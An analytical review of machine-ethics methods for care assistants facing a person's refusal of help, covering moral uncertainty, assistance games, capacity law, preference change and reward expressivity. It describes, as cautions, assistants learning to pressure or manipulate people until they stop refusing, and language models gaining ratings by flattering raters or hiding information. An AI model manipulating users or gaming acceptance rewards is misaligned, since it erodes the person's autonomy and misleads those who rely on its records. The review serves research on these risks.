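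Draper and Sorell wrote the cases to bring out conflicts between six values they had already proposed, so it isn't surprising that participants recognised those values. The exception for safety is better evidence, because it went against the researchers' own view. Neither study counted votes, and the Swiss one had only five residents from a single home. Both studies still found that a refusal normally stands, that people may first try to change the person's mind, and that serious danger can change the answer. Zhong and Schmiedel mention an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which caregivers and medical staff reached similar decisions about an older person who ignored a robot's medication reminders. They disagreed about filming the person in the bathroom to detect falls. So the Andersons may be right that a consensus exists for the missed tablet, or at least for one version of it.

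### What a fitted rule leaves out

These answers would be difficult to turn into training data for MedEthEx, which needs a verdict on two actions at one moment. The participants mostly described sequences, such as encouraging the person twice, accepting the refusal and telling the therapist. Many of their verdicts were also conditional. Some of Draper and Sorell's participants said their answer depended on what Louis had agreed to before the robot arrived. Others asked what role the robot had, since people expect a servant to obey but would not expect a nurse to suggest a game of poker.

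A therapist in the Swiss study said that whether it is worth saying "two more sentences" to someone who has refused depends on whether they are still weighing it up, and doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. Two residents may have the same scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, but a therapist may persist with one and give up on the other because of their facial expressions. A program that learns from records of what therapists did can only treat the difference as inconsistency, so it may learn to try again half the time, which none of the therapists does.

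Pooling everyone's verdicts causes a different problem. Five of the 23 people in the Swiss study were residents. If each person had one vote, the other groups could easily outvote the residents on whether a robot should press a resident who has said no. Giving the residents more weight might be fairer, but the designer would then be choosing weights again, this time for people instead of values.

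### Voting between theories

A designer can also accept that the disagreement will last, and have the assistant work with several moral theories at once. This addresses **moral uncertainty**, which is uncertainty about which theory or judgement is correct, rather than about the facts. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, published by Ecoffet and Lehman in 2021. The designer gives each theory a credence, or degree of confidence. Each theory then votes on what to do at every step. It has a limited budget of votes and is trained to use them effectively.

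As a simplified example, suppose the designer has 60% credence in a theory that forbids all overrides and 40% in a theory that counts only health. The autonomy theory gets 60 votes and the health theory 40, to divide between two refusals, one of a painkiller and one of insulin. Under the autonomy theory both overrides are equally wrong, so 30 of its votes go to each refusal. Under the health theory the painkiller hardly matters, so 5 of its votes go there and 35 go to the insulin. The assistant therefore respects the refusal of the painkiller and reports the refusal of insulin.

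This is a sensible compromise, and the designer didn't have to convert autonomy into health to get it, but it isn't stable. If the autonomy theory cast 24 votes on the painkiller and 36 on the insulin, it would win both, until the health theory changed its votes in response. Whether the person's refusal is respected could then depend on which theory had learned the better voting strategy, which has no moral significance.

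### Avoiding foreseeable regret

Kolker and colleagues' **multi-moral MDP** keeps the usual states, actions and transition probabilities but replaces the single reward with a set of moral theories, with no credences attached. Each theory has its own measure of what happens, which can be a number, as in utilitarianism, or a record of whether the assistant broke a rule. The people responsible for the system can rank some theories above others or leave them tied. For ties, the method uses hypothetical retrospection, an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The assistant considers each way its policy could turn out and checks whether the decision would seem wrong in hindsight.

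Kolker and colleagues compare this to regret, but as *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) explains, the word refers to a flaw in the decision and not to a feeling. A bad result alone is not enough. If a company chooses to research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives, and the research fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was worth taking at the time. If it makes a beauty product instead, it does. An outcome is regrettable under a theory only if both of these are true of some other policy:

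1. It could have led to an outcome that the theory ranks higher.
2. It also had better prospects under that theory when the decision was made.

A policy's **non-acceptability** is the probability of a regrettable outcome, added up over the theories:

$$\mathcal{N}(\pi) = \sum_{m} \Pr(\text{the outcome of } \pi \text{ is regrettable under theory } m)$$

The assistant chooses the policy with the lowest total. If that total is zero, nobody could fault the decision under any of the theories. If every policy has a total above zero, the situation is a moral dilemma.

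### The stolen insulin

Their example is an old dilemma from the philosophy of law. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it. In the simple version, his next delivery is two hours away. Each hour he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying, so he survives both hours with a probability of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, there are four possible outcomes:

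| Outcome of stealing | Probability | Value at −10 per death |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.1 | −20 |

The expected value of stealing is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting, so a utilitarian would steal. Under a theory that forbids all theft, Hal should wait.

Suppose the two theories are tied. If Hal waits and dies, the utilitarian can point to an alternative with better prospects that might have saved him, so waiting is regrettable with a probability of 0.84. Stealing is never regrettable for the utilitarian, even if both people die, because it was the better bet. But it breaks the rule against theft for certain, so its total is 1. Waiting has the lower total, and Hal should stay at home. (Waiting an hour and then stealing does worse than either, at 1.16.)

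Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version with 200 minutes to wait. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin, he may be arrested on the way, and he has to search the house. Kolker and colleagues also replaced the utilitarian theory with two others, one that counts only Hal's life and one that counts only Carla's. With these tied, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the rule against theft raised the non-acceptability to 0.237, but stealing was still the best policy.

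The increase of 0.128 seems to be the probability that Hal gets as far as taking the insulin. He has to survive the journey, avoid arrest and survive the search, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Waiting for 200 minutes would almost certainly kill him. The rule against theft counts for less in the longer version because Hal will probably die before he can break it, which is a strange reason to judge a plan to steal more favourably. A milder rule, which allows theft if Hal leaves enough money, gave 0.147, and under that rule he left as much as he could.

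### When theories disagree about an override

Hal's dilemma sets one person's life against another's property and safety, whereas refused help concerns a single person's good, but the method transfers easily. Suppose someone has refused a dose twice, the assistant can record or report the refusal, and a report always gets the dose taken in time. Suppose also that a health theory and a rule against reporting refusals rank equally. If missing the dose causes harm with probability $q$, recording the refusal is regrettable with probability $q$, while reporting it is certain to break the rule and so scores 1. Even if the harm is death, the assistant therefore records every refusal unless that harm is certain.

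A more careful rule would protect a refusal from being reported only if it is informed and competent. If $r$ is the probability that this refusal is both, reporting scores $r$, and the assistant reports when $q > r$. This rule takes some account of confusion, but it still ignores how bad the harm is. A headache and a fatal coma count the same if they are equally likely. If $q$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 0.9 for the drowsy woman who has ignored her insulin reminders, the assistant would leave her alone, although her death would be far worse than an unnecessary phone call.

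Voting handles this case better, because the health theory can save its votes for the refusals where most is at stake. It does worse when someone makes an informed refusal of life-saving treatment, as the religious believer does, because the health theory would use all its votes against him. Whether his refusal stood would depend on the designer's credences and on how many votes the autonomy theory had left. Under hypothetical retrospection, an assistant that was sure he had made an informed choice would respect his refusal unless harm were equally certain.

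Ranking the theories settles the conflict in advance. In the insulin experiments, Hal had to stay at home when Carla's life ranked first, because no risk to her was permissible. When his own life ranked first, any chance of saving it justified the risk to her. Applied to refusals, such a ranking is again a lexical priority, and someone has to decide the order. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the system's stakeholders, including owners, regulators and the people affected. As with the weights, the person herself has the best claim to decide when only her own life is at stake.

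## Learning from the person being helped

If the person has the best claim to decide, the assistant could try to learn what she wants. It can ask her and watch what she does, or try things and see how she reacts. In each case, the assistant has to work out what her refusals are evidence of.

### Wishes as a hidden state

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the right ethical standard as hidden information that a robot learns about as it acts. This approach addresses a problem raised by Stuart Armstrong. A robot that maximises a mixture of possible ethical standards, weighted by probability, may avoid asking which standard is correct, because the answer could change its objective and make its present plans look bad. Abel and colleagues instead put the standard into the hidden state of a POMDP. The objective then stays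 fixed and only the robot's belief about the standard changes, so the robot gains nothing by staying ignorant.

In one of their examples, a person sends a robot to fetch something from a room that is on fire. The short route will probably destroy the robot, while the long route carries a 5% risk that the object burns first. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. Asking costs 0.5 and settles the matter. Without discounting, the published values are:

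| | Person cares more about the robot | Person cares more about the object |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask. But by these numbers, asking is best only if the chance that the person cares more about the object is between 62.5% and 97%. At 50%, the long route is slightly better, worth 5.7 against 5.6 for asking. The 5.7 seems to leave out the penalty of 10 for losing the object. With the penalty included, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking is worth 5.35, so the robot should ask.

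The model also puts no limit on what an answer can permit. In another of the paper's examples, a robot is unsure whether the ethical act is to bake someone a cake or to kill three people. It asks a companion and does whatever the companion recommends.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player in the problem. In what researchers now usually call an **assistance game**, a person and a robot both act, and both receive the same reward

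$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. Only the person can observe $\theta$, which never changes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these as it watches what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of a situation and a possible $\theta$. Its belief about $\theta$ is all the robot needs to remember about the past.

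The person benefits when the robot succeeds, so she has a reason to teach it. In one example, a person makes two items of stationery, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that did not know her preferences would conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

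A person can also refuse help in a way that teaches the assistant, for example by saying "not today, but ask me tomorrow" when ignoring the reminder would be easier. But the assistant has to know when someone is teaching it. If it takes silence as a hint when the person is just tired, it will learn something false.

Some of the original assumptions remain ten years later. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the person knows the objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round but fixes their sequence before the game begins, so the assistant cannot alter them. Both assumptions are doubtful when a person refuses help, because a confused person may not know what would serve her own aims, and a persistent assistant may change what she wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that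 an assistant should stay uncertain about the person's condition as well as her preferences. In an assistance game, this means adding her condition to the hidden state.

The problem is harder still when the assistant also serves relatives. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and uses each person's behaviour to learn what they want. People then have a reason to mislead the robot. If an assistant weighed a resident's dislike of alerts against her daughter's worry, for example, each of them would do better by exaggerating.

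The assistant's list of possible wishes can also be too short, as it was for the robot that took a request for a bag as a request for cigarettes. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a language model keep proposing new goals while someone steers a robot arm with a joystick. The robot helps only when it is more than 80% sure of the goal, and even then its command makes up a tenth of the movement. It caps its confidence in any goal at 95%, and it hands back full control if the person's movements fit none of the goals. Twelve people from a university campus tried it, and eleven preferred it both to steering unaided and to two rival systems. Users said one of the rivals "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." Handing back control is a good default for someone who can steer, but it helps less with a missed tablet, where it means accepting the refusal.

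### What a question is worth

In an invented example, someone refuses a tablet, and the assistant can't directly observe whether she is confused but estimates a 30% chance that she is. The penalty is 10 for overriding a considered refusal and 20 for respecting a confused one. The assistant can also ask whether she knows what the tablet is for and what happens without it. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5 because it annoys her, and her answer has a 90% chance of correctly showing whether she is confused.

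| | If her refusal is considered (70%) | If she is confused (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the refusal | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Override it | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ask, then go by the answer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Without the question, the assistant should respect her refusal, but only just. If $p$ is the probability that she is confused, overriding is better when

$$20p > 10(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

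Asking has an expected loss of $1.5 + p$, so it is better than both alternatives when $p$ is between about 8% and 77%. The answer can sometimes be wrong and asking is still worthwhile. At $p = 0.3$, the answer has to be right more than 58% of the time.

These results assume that people's answers reveal confusion as reliably as they reveal understanding. If half of the confused people give a convincing answer, the loss from asking rises from 1.8 to 4.2. Asking again may not help, because someone who is convincingly wrong will probably give the same answer. *Vision* (2026) suggests that an assistant could recognise when ambiguity has persisted despite its observations, since further questions may then achieve little. It also suggests letting people set a budget for questions, postpone them, or mark times when the assistant shouldn't interrupt.

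Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this kind of calculation into language-model assistants. Given an ambiguous request, their program generates several guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions to estimate whether asking is worthwhile. In a test on planning household tasks with simulated users, the program satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, which asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

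The calculation also includes the value of any correction the user makes after the assistant acts. When corrections were easy, the program often chose to act without asking and let the user object. This is sensible for drafts and shopping lists but risky for refusals. Suppose the override in the example is a call to a neighbour, which the person can cancel with a loss to her of 2. If everyone with a considered refusal cancels and no confused person does, calling first has an expected loss of $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$, which is better than asking. But if half of those with a considered refusal are too tired or too polite to cancel, the expected loss is 4.2. The policy also requires someone who has already refused to refuse again before the assistant respects her decision.

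### The presumption of capacity

The assistant's 30% must come from somewhere. Suppose one resident in ten is confused at any given time, that confused residents refuse the tablet 40% of the time, and that the others refuse it 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the probability of confusion from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 31\%.$$

If confused residents refused half the time, the result would be 36%. That is above one third, so an assistant that couldn't ask would override her even though her refusal was the only evidence of confusion.

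The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, rules this out for people who make decisions about someone's care. They must assume that an adult has capacity unless they establish otherwise, and they may not conclude that she lacks it merely because her decision is unwise. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they treat her as unable to. Her inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so being misinformed is not enough.

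The Act's standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The assistant's threshold of one third is lower, and it falls further as the stakes rise. If respecting a confused refusal carried a penalty of 190 instead of 20, the assistant would override anyone with more than a 5% chance of being confused. Under the Act, a dangerous refusal may need a more careful assessment, but the standard of proof stays the same.

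Starting with a very low probability of confusion doesn't adequately represent the presumption, because a large enough loss outweighs any probability above zero. A constraint fits better, such as barring the assistant from overriding anyone until it has tried to explain and ask, and then allowing an override only if confusion is more likely than not. This changes little in the original example, where an answer that suggests confusion raises the probability of confusion to 79%, enough to allow an override. But with a loss of 190 and a 10% chance of confusion that no question can resolve, the assistant must accept an expected loss of 19 when the expected loss from overriding is only 9. Someone who finds that difference unacceptable is objecting to the presumption itself, not only to how the designer has modelled it.

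The 79% is also only as accurate as the model that produced it, which is another reason for the assistant to only call someone to check on her.

### What she would have chosen

Showing that someone is confused doesn't settle what to do for her. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from a case by the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, distracted, boards a train going the wrong way. The other pulls him off. London and Heidari hold that paternalism towards a competent adult is justified only if four conditions are met:

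1. The helper knows what the person would choose if well informed and thinking clearly, given the person's own values.
2. The person is unaware of some fact that would lead to that choice.
3. There is no way, in the circumstances, to tell the person in time.
4. The burden of the interference doesn't outweigh the risk it averts. The friend may grab an arm but not stop the whole train.

An assistant that can talk will usually fail the third condition if it overrides someone without explaining first. The first condition is also demanding, because it requires knowing the person's values, which London and Heidari expect helpers will often misjudge. They think justified paternalism is rare, and they don't recommend designing AI to be paternalistic. Their more favourable examples are restrictions people impose on themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages while drunk. They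 contrast these with a system that someone buys to monitor an older relative and report back. If the relative cares more about privacy than safety, the system serves the buyer's idea of a good life.

For people who can't decide at all, London and Heidari endorse **substituted judgement**, under which a proxy tries to make the decision that the person would have made. The assistant should therefore estimate what that decision would have been, not just whether the person is confused. In the tablet example, respecting a confused refusal had a loss of 20 on the assumption that she would accept the tablet if she were thinking clearly. Suppose instead that half of the confused people would have refused anyway. Respecting the refusal then goes against what someone would have chosen only 15% of the time, for an expected loss of 3, while overriding it does so 85% of the time, for an expected loss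 of 8.5. Similarly, if the religious believer who turned down the antibiotic later became delirious and kept refusing it, his obvious confusion would not be a reason to treat him.

Critics of substituted judgement point out that other people may find it hard to know what someone would have wanted. An assistant that has helped a person for years might have more evidence of what they would have wanted.

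### The assistant as moral avatar

In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), Misselhorn makes a similar proposal, that a care robot should act as its user's **moral avatar**, an extension of the user's own moral character. Misselhorn objects that the Andersons' method lets a group of experts decide how much a patient's autonomy matters, which is itself paternalistic, and that adding public opinion would only combine the experts' view with the majority's.

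Interviews and focus groups with people who need care would first establish which values matter to them. Each user would then respond to scenarios about everyday conflicts, such as how insistently the robot should intervene when someone hasn't moved for a while. The robot would infer from the answers how this user ranks health, privacy and other values, and would keep refining this profile as they lived together. The user could overrule it at any time. Misselhorn prefers scenarios to silent observation because collecting data on someone's behaviour may already violate the privacy they would have ranked highly.

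One objection is that people give up some of their autonomy when they delegate moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when users can't, and that working through the scenarios exercises their moral judgement. This reply is good but limited. It also implies that the profile matters when the user has said nothing, for instance when she hasn't moved for an hour, but matters little when she is present and says no, since the robot must then obey.

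Misselhorn intends the avatar only for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. Many people who fit that description when the robot arrives will develop dementia later. If the avatar keeps learning after that, its profile will reflect the user's confused choices as well as considered ones. If it stops learning, it will continue to apply values the user may really have given up.

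### When acceptance is the reward

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a person whose preferences change. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her present one. It might also have influenced her change of mind.

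They extend the MDP so that the person's way of judging outcomes, $\theta_t$, can change over time, partly because of what the assistant does. An assistant that learns by trial from people's reactions typically maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

so each step counts as the person sees it at that step. This seems respectful, but it pays the assistant to make her easier to please. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, which scores −100. Once they have won him over, he scores each further one at +100. If the system plans over three steps or more, its best policy is to convert him.

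Refused help works the same way if acceptance is the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant earns 1 point each day the person takes her tablet without complaint, and that she does so half the time. If it instead presses her hard for a week, she complains every day, so it earns nothing and falls 3.5 points behind. After that she has stopped arguing and takes the tablet on 95% of days. The assistant makes up the difference in another eight days, so pressing her is the better policy over any period longer than about two weeks. The assistant can learn this policy without being programmed to follow it, by pressing people now and then and detecting that acceptance goes up. In the earlier planned policy, the nagging ended when the person gave in. Here the pressure has changed the person herself, and her records look like those of a resident who is happy with her care.

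A shorter planning horizon would prevent this strategy, because the benefit would come after the horizon ends, but Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons cause other problems. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust later, so only a system that plans ahead learns to avoid it. Similarly, an assistant that optimizes only for today's dose may frighten someone into taking it, even if she then stops believing its warnings.

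They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Judge the assistant's acts by | Problem |
|---|---|
| Her view at the time of each act | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Her view at the end | Any way of winning her over by then will do |
| Her view at the start | She can be stuck with wishes she has outgrown |
| The views she would have had without the assistant | She can't benefit from good influence, and bad influence is still possible |
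| Her view at the time, but without changing how her views develop | The assistant may be able to do little or nothing |
| Her view of the next step only | Quick influence still pays, and the assistant plans badly |
| The one view the designer considers correct | The designer has to say which version of her is right |
| Every view she could come to hold, each of which must prefer the assistant to no assistant | Often only doing nothing passes |

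Putting her changing views into the state doesn't solve this, since the designer still has to decide which of them count. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a single right answer, but point out that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without one.

A combination of measures might work reasonably well for a tablet. The designer could let Alice's first instruction stand until she cancels it at a calm moment, ensure that the assistant gains nothing from the cancellation, and leave acceptance out of the reward. Rewarding health instead would remove the direct gain from pleasing her, but it would not stop the assistant from wearing her down, since a person who has given up arguing takes more of her tablets.

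### Learning when to prompt

Some health apps already learn when to prompt people and take account of the burden of prompting. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks to people who want to be more active. Up to five times a day, its learning algorithm chooses whether to send a suggestion, and its reward is the number of steps the person takes in the next half hour. It also keeps a running count of recent prompts, called the dosage, to estimate how much a prompt now will weaken later ones. In an early six-week trial, where the app sent prompts at random, the suggestions made people walk more at first, but the effect faded over the weeks.

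HeartSteps thus avoids prompting people so often that they stop responding. But it measures the burden of prompts in lost steps, so someone who resents every prompt and gets up anyway appears to bear no burden. An assistant rewarded for acceptance would learn to pressure such a person. This is a smaller concern for an app whose users share its aim and can delete it than for a robot that a care home has installed.

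*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on AI that adapts to the people it works with, few of them about care. Nine of the systems learned when or how to intervene and six used rules or thresholds, while most of the others had only one kind of intervention. Only ten works modelled uncertainty about the human, mostly from broad traits, questionnaires or how much people relied on the AI. Only eleven followed people beyond a single episode. Wearing someone down takes many episodes, so most of these studies could not have detected it.

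Assurance is further behind. Moghaddam and Alipour write that almost none of the works they reviewed directly address what a learned policy may do, to whom, and under what uncertainty. They recommend giving such policies version histories and explicit limits on their authority, so that someone can audit and withdraw them. In a care home, staff could then see that the assistant began to remind one resident twice as often in March, and restore the February version. Moghaddam and Alipour chose the works to cover as many kinds of mechanism as possible, so the counts don't show how common each practice is in products.

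### Testing language-model assistants

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which Carroll and colleagues compare to judging by the view the person holds at the end. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models nevertheless support their users' agency, defined as the capacity to willfully shape one's own future. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each of six behaviours, and another model scored the replies, deducting points for specific faults.

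| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
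| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Scores varied a lot between developers and versions. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at leaving unusual values alone, with 25.1%. Its Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. But the four newest models tested scored from 62% to 81% on asking clarifying questions, which twelve of the older models almost never did. Those four included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which are now more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models.

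Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The marking model agreed moderately with their average rating ($\alpha = 0.58$, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual raters agreed much less with the average of the other raters ($\alpha = 0.32$), so people differ on what supports someone's agency.

Part of the disagreement may come from mixing two ideas of autonomy. Following someone's love of palindromes respects a choice she has made. In the test on important decisions, the model scores well if it declines to decide for a user who has explicitly asked it to and given reasons. Declining may promote the user's autonomy, but it goes against the user's request. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer a lower-scoring assistant, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

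The test on unusual values comes closest to testing refused help, but its users make odd choices about things like money, with no risk to their health. Every test is also a single exchange, so the model never has to respond to a second "no". A test of refused help could have a simulated user repeatedly refuse a medicine over several weeks, showing signs of confusion in only some versions. It would have to score how the assistant responded to each refusal, and whether a user who finally agreed had learned something new or had just grown tired of refusing.

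## Whether respect for a person's choice can be an objective

Scoring an assistant on how it handles refusals assumes that a score can represent respect. Methods that use weights, constraints or learned preferences all make some version of this assumption. Some critics think no ranking of outcomes can represent respect. Others accept that a ranking could produce the right behaviour, but think it would misrepresent why the behaviour is right, or would fail once the assistant planned ahead.

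### Respect in a ranking of outcomes

The simplest objection runs as follows:

1. An optimiser ranks outcomes and chooses the act that leads to the best one.
2. Respecting a refusal depends on what the assistant does, whatever comes of it.
3. So no ranking of outcomes can represent respect.

The conclusion follows only if an outcome excludes the act that brought it about, but an outcome can include that act. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes how to **consequentialise** a moral theory, which means taking whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank instead. If the theory forbids overriding competent refusals, every outcome that includes such an override ranks below every outcome that doesn't, so the best outcome always comes from an act the theory allows. Portmore argues that this works for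 any plausible moral theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that James Dreier draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks that if two theories agree about every possible act, they differ only as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. In that case, it makes no difference whether a designer calls respect a constraint or an objective.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that the recipe has limits. Brown assumes a single ranking that applies to everyone, and proves that a theory fits such a ranking only if it meets three conditions:

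- **Agent neutrality.** If one agent may choose an outcome from a set, so may anyone else who chooses from the same set. Suppose either the assistant or a care worker will override someone. Under a rule against doing the overriding oneself, each should leave it to the other, so they would have to rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders.
- **No dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible. A theory that forbids both reporting a refusal and letting someone go without insulin fails this condition.
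- **Dominance.** If one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the second can't be right in any situation where the first is available.

Dominance excludes some fairly sensible rules. For example, a rule might let the assistant go along with any choice that leaves the person at least 80% as well off as the best option would. With Brown's numbers, if the options score 100, 80 and 60, the minimum is 80, so the 100 and the 80 are both acceptable. If the 60 is replaced with 120, the minimum rises to 96, and the 100 is still acceptable but the 80 is not. The 100 and the 80 rank equally in the first case but not in the second, so no single ranking fits both.

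These limits matter less to the designer of an assistant than to a philosopher defending a theory of the good. A reward function is for one agent, so it can penalise that agent's own overrides without implying anything about how a care worker should rank things. This leaves no single good for everyone to maximise, which is Brown's objection, but the designer doesn't need one. The assistant still has to do something in a dilemma, so its designer has to rank the bad options. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* describes at least five ways to accommodate theories that contain dilemmas. To deal with dominance, the designer can record the available options in the state, so that accepting 80 when 120 was on offer counts as a different outcome from accepting 80 when it wasn't.

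### Report both residents or neither

A reward function is more restrictive than a ranking of outcomes, because it gives each step a number and adds the numbers up. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is enough to represent every goal, a claim known as the **reward hypothesis**. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that it isn't enough if the reward can depend only on the current step.

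A case with two decisions shows why. Ada and Ben are residents in the same condition who have refused the same medicine. The assistant decides about Ada first and then about Ben, and to be fair it must report both of them or neither. Let $f$ be the reward for the decision about Ada and $g$ the reward for the decision about Ben, with any discount included. A policy that does $x$ about Ada and $y$ about Ben has the value $V(x,y) = f(x) + g(y)$. It follows that

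$$V(\text{report, report}) + V(\text{record, record}) = V(\text{report, record}) + V(\text{record, report}),$$

because both sides add up the same four rewards. Suppose the two uniform policies both have the highest possible value, $M$. The left side is then $2M$, so the right side is too. Neither mixed policy can be worth more than $M$, so each must be worth exactly $M$. Any reward that makes both uniform policies best therefore makes the unfair ones best as well. It doesn't help to ask for less, such as both uniform policies merely scoring higher than both mixed ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

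The problem disappears if the state at the second decision includes what the assistant did about Ada. The reward for the decision about Ben can then be 0 if it matches the one about Ada and −1 if it doesn't, so the uniform policies score 0 and the mixed ones score −1.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists five axioms that preferences must satisfy for a reward of this kind to represent them. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth requires, roughly, that an earlier step never reverses a preference between two futures. Here, reporting Ben is better if the assistant has reported Ada and worse if it hasn't. This breaks the fifth axiom, so the reward can't represent the preference unless the state includes whether the assistant reported Ada.

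Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists. A designer could use it to discover that the state is missing something. In their tests on small random problems, a set of acceptable policies was harder to express with a reward the more the policies differed.

Another solution is to keep the state as it was and use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For Ada and Ben, it is enough to require the same expected number of reports for both. But a policy that tosses a separate coin for each resident also meets this requirement, yet treats them differently half the time.

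### Rewards for "never"

A designer who already knows the right policy can write a reward for it if the policy is deterministic and needs no memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the reward can be +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But this designer has already decided how to treat every refusal, so the reward only encodes those decisions.

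Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to identify the best one, because a learning program often ends up with a different one. They prove that a single reward can do this only if the goal is a weighted sum of the separate objectives, so it can't represent lexical priority or constraints except in trivial cases.

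This is consistent with the earlier theorem that a large enough weight can secure ethical behaviour, because that theorem covers only the best policy. In the missed-dose example with $h = 20$, a weight of 21 per report makes "remind, then record" the best policy, and so does a lexical priority for avoiding reports. But the two methods rank some worse policies differently. One such policy records every refusal at once, and another reminds people and then reports 1% of those who refuse again. The first is better under lexical priority, because it never reports anyone, but worse under the weighted reward, where it loses 20 and the second loses about 13. A much higher weight would correct the order for this pair, but not if the share reported were small enough. An assistant that learns imperfectly could therefore settle on a policy that scores very close to the best but occasionally reports people.

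Using a reward also assumes that preferences satisfy Bowling and colleagues' other axioms. One of them, completeness, rules out options that can't be compared, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes. Another is independence, under which mixing two options equally with the same third option can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate this axiom. Suppose the assistant may report at most half of all refusals. Recording every refusal is then better than reporting every one, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss replaces each policy with "record" half the time. The first policy still reports no refusals, but the second now reports half of them, which is within the limit and better for people's health, so the order reverses.

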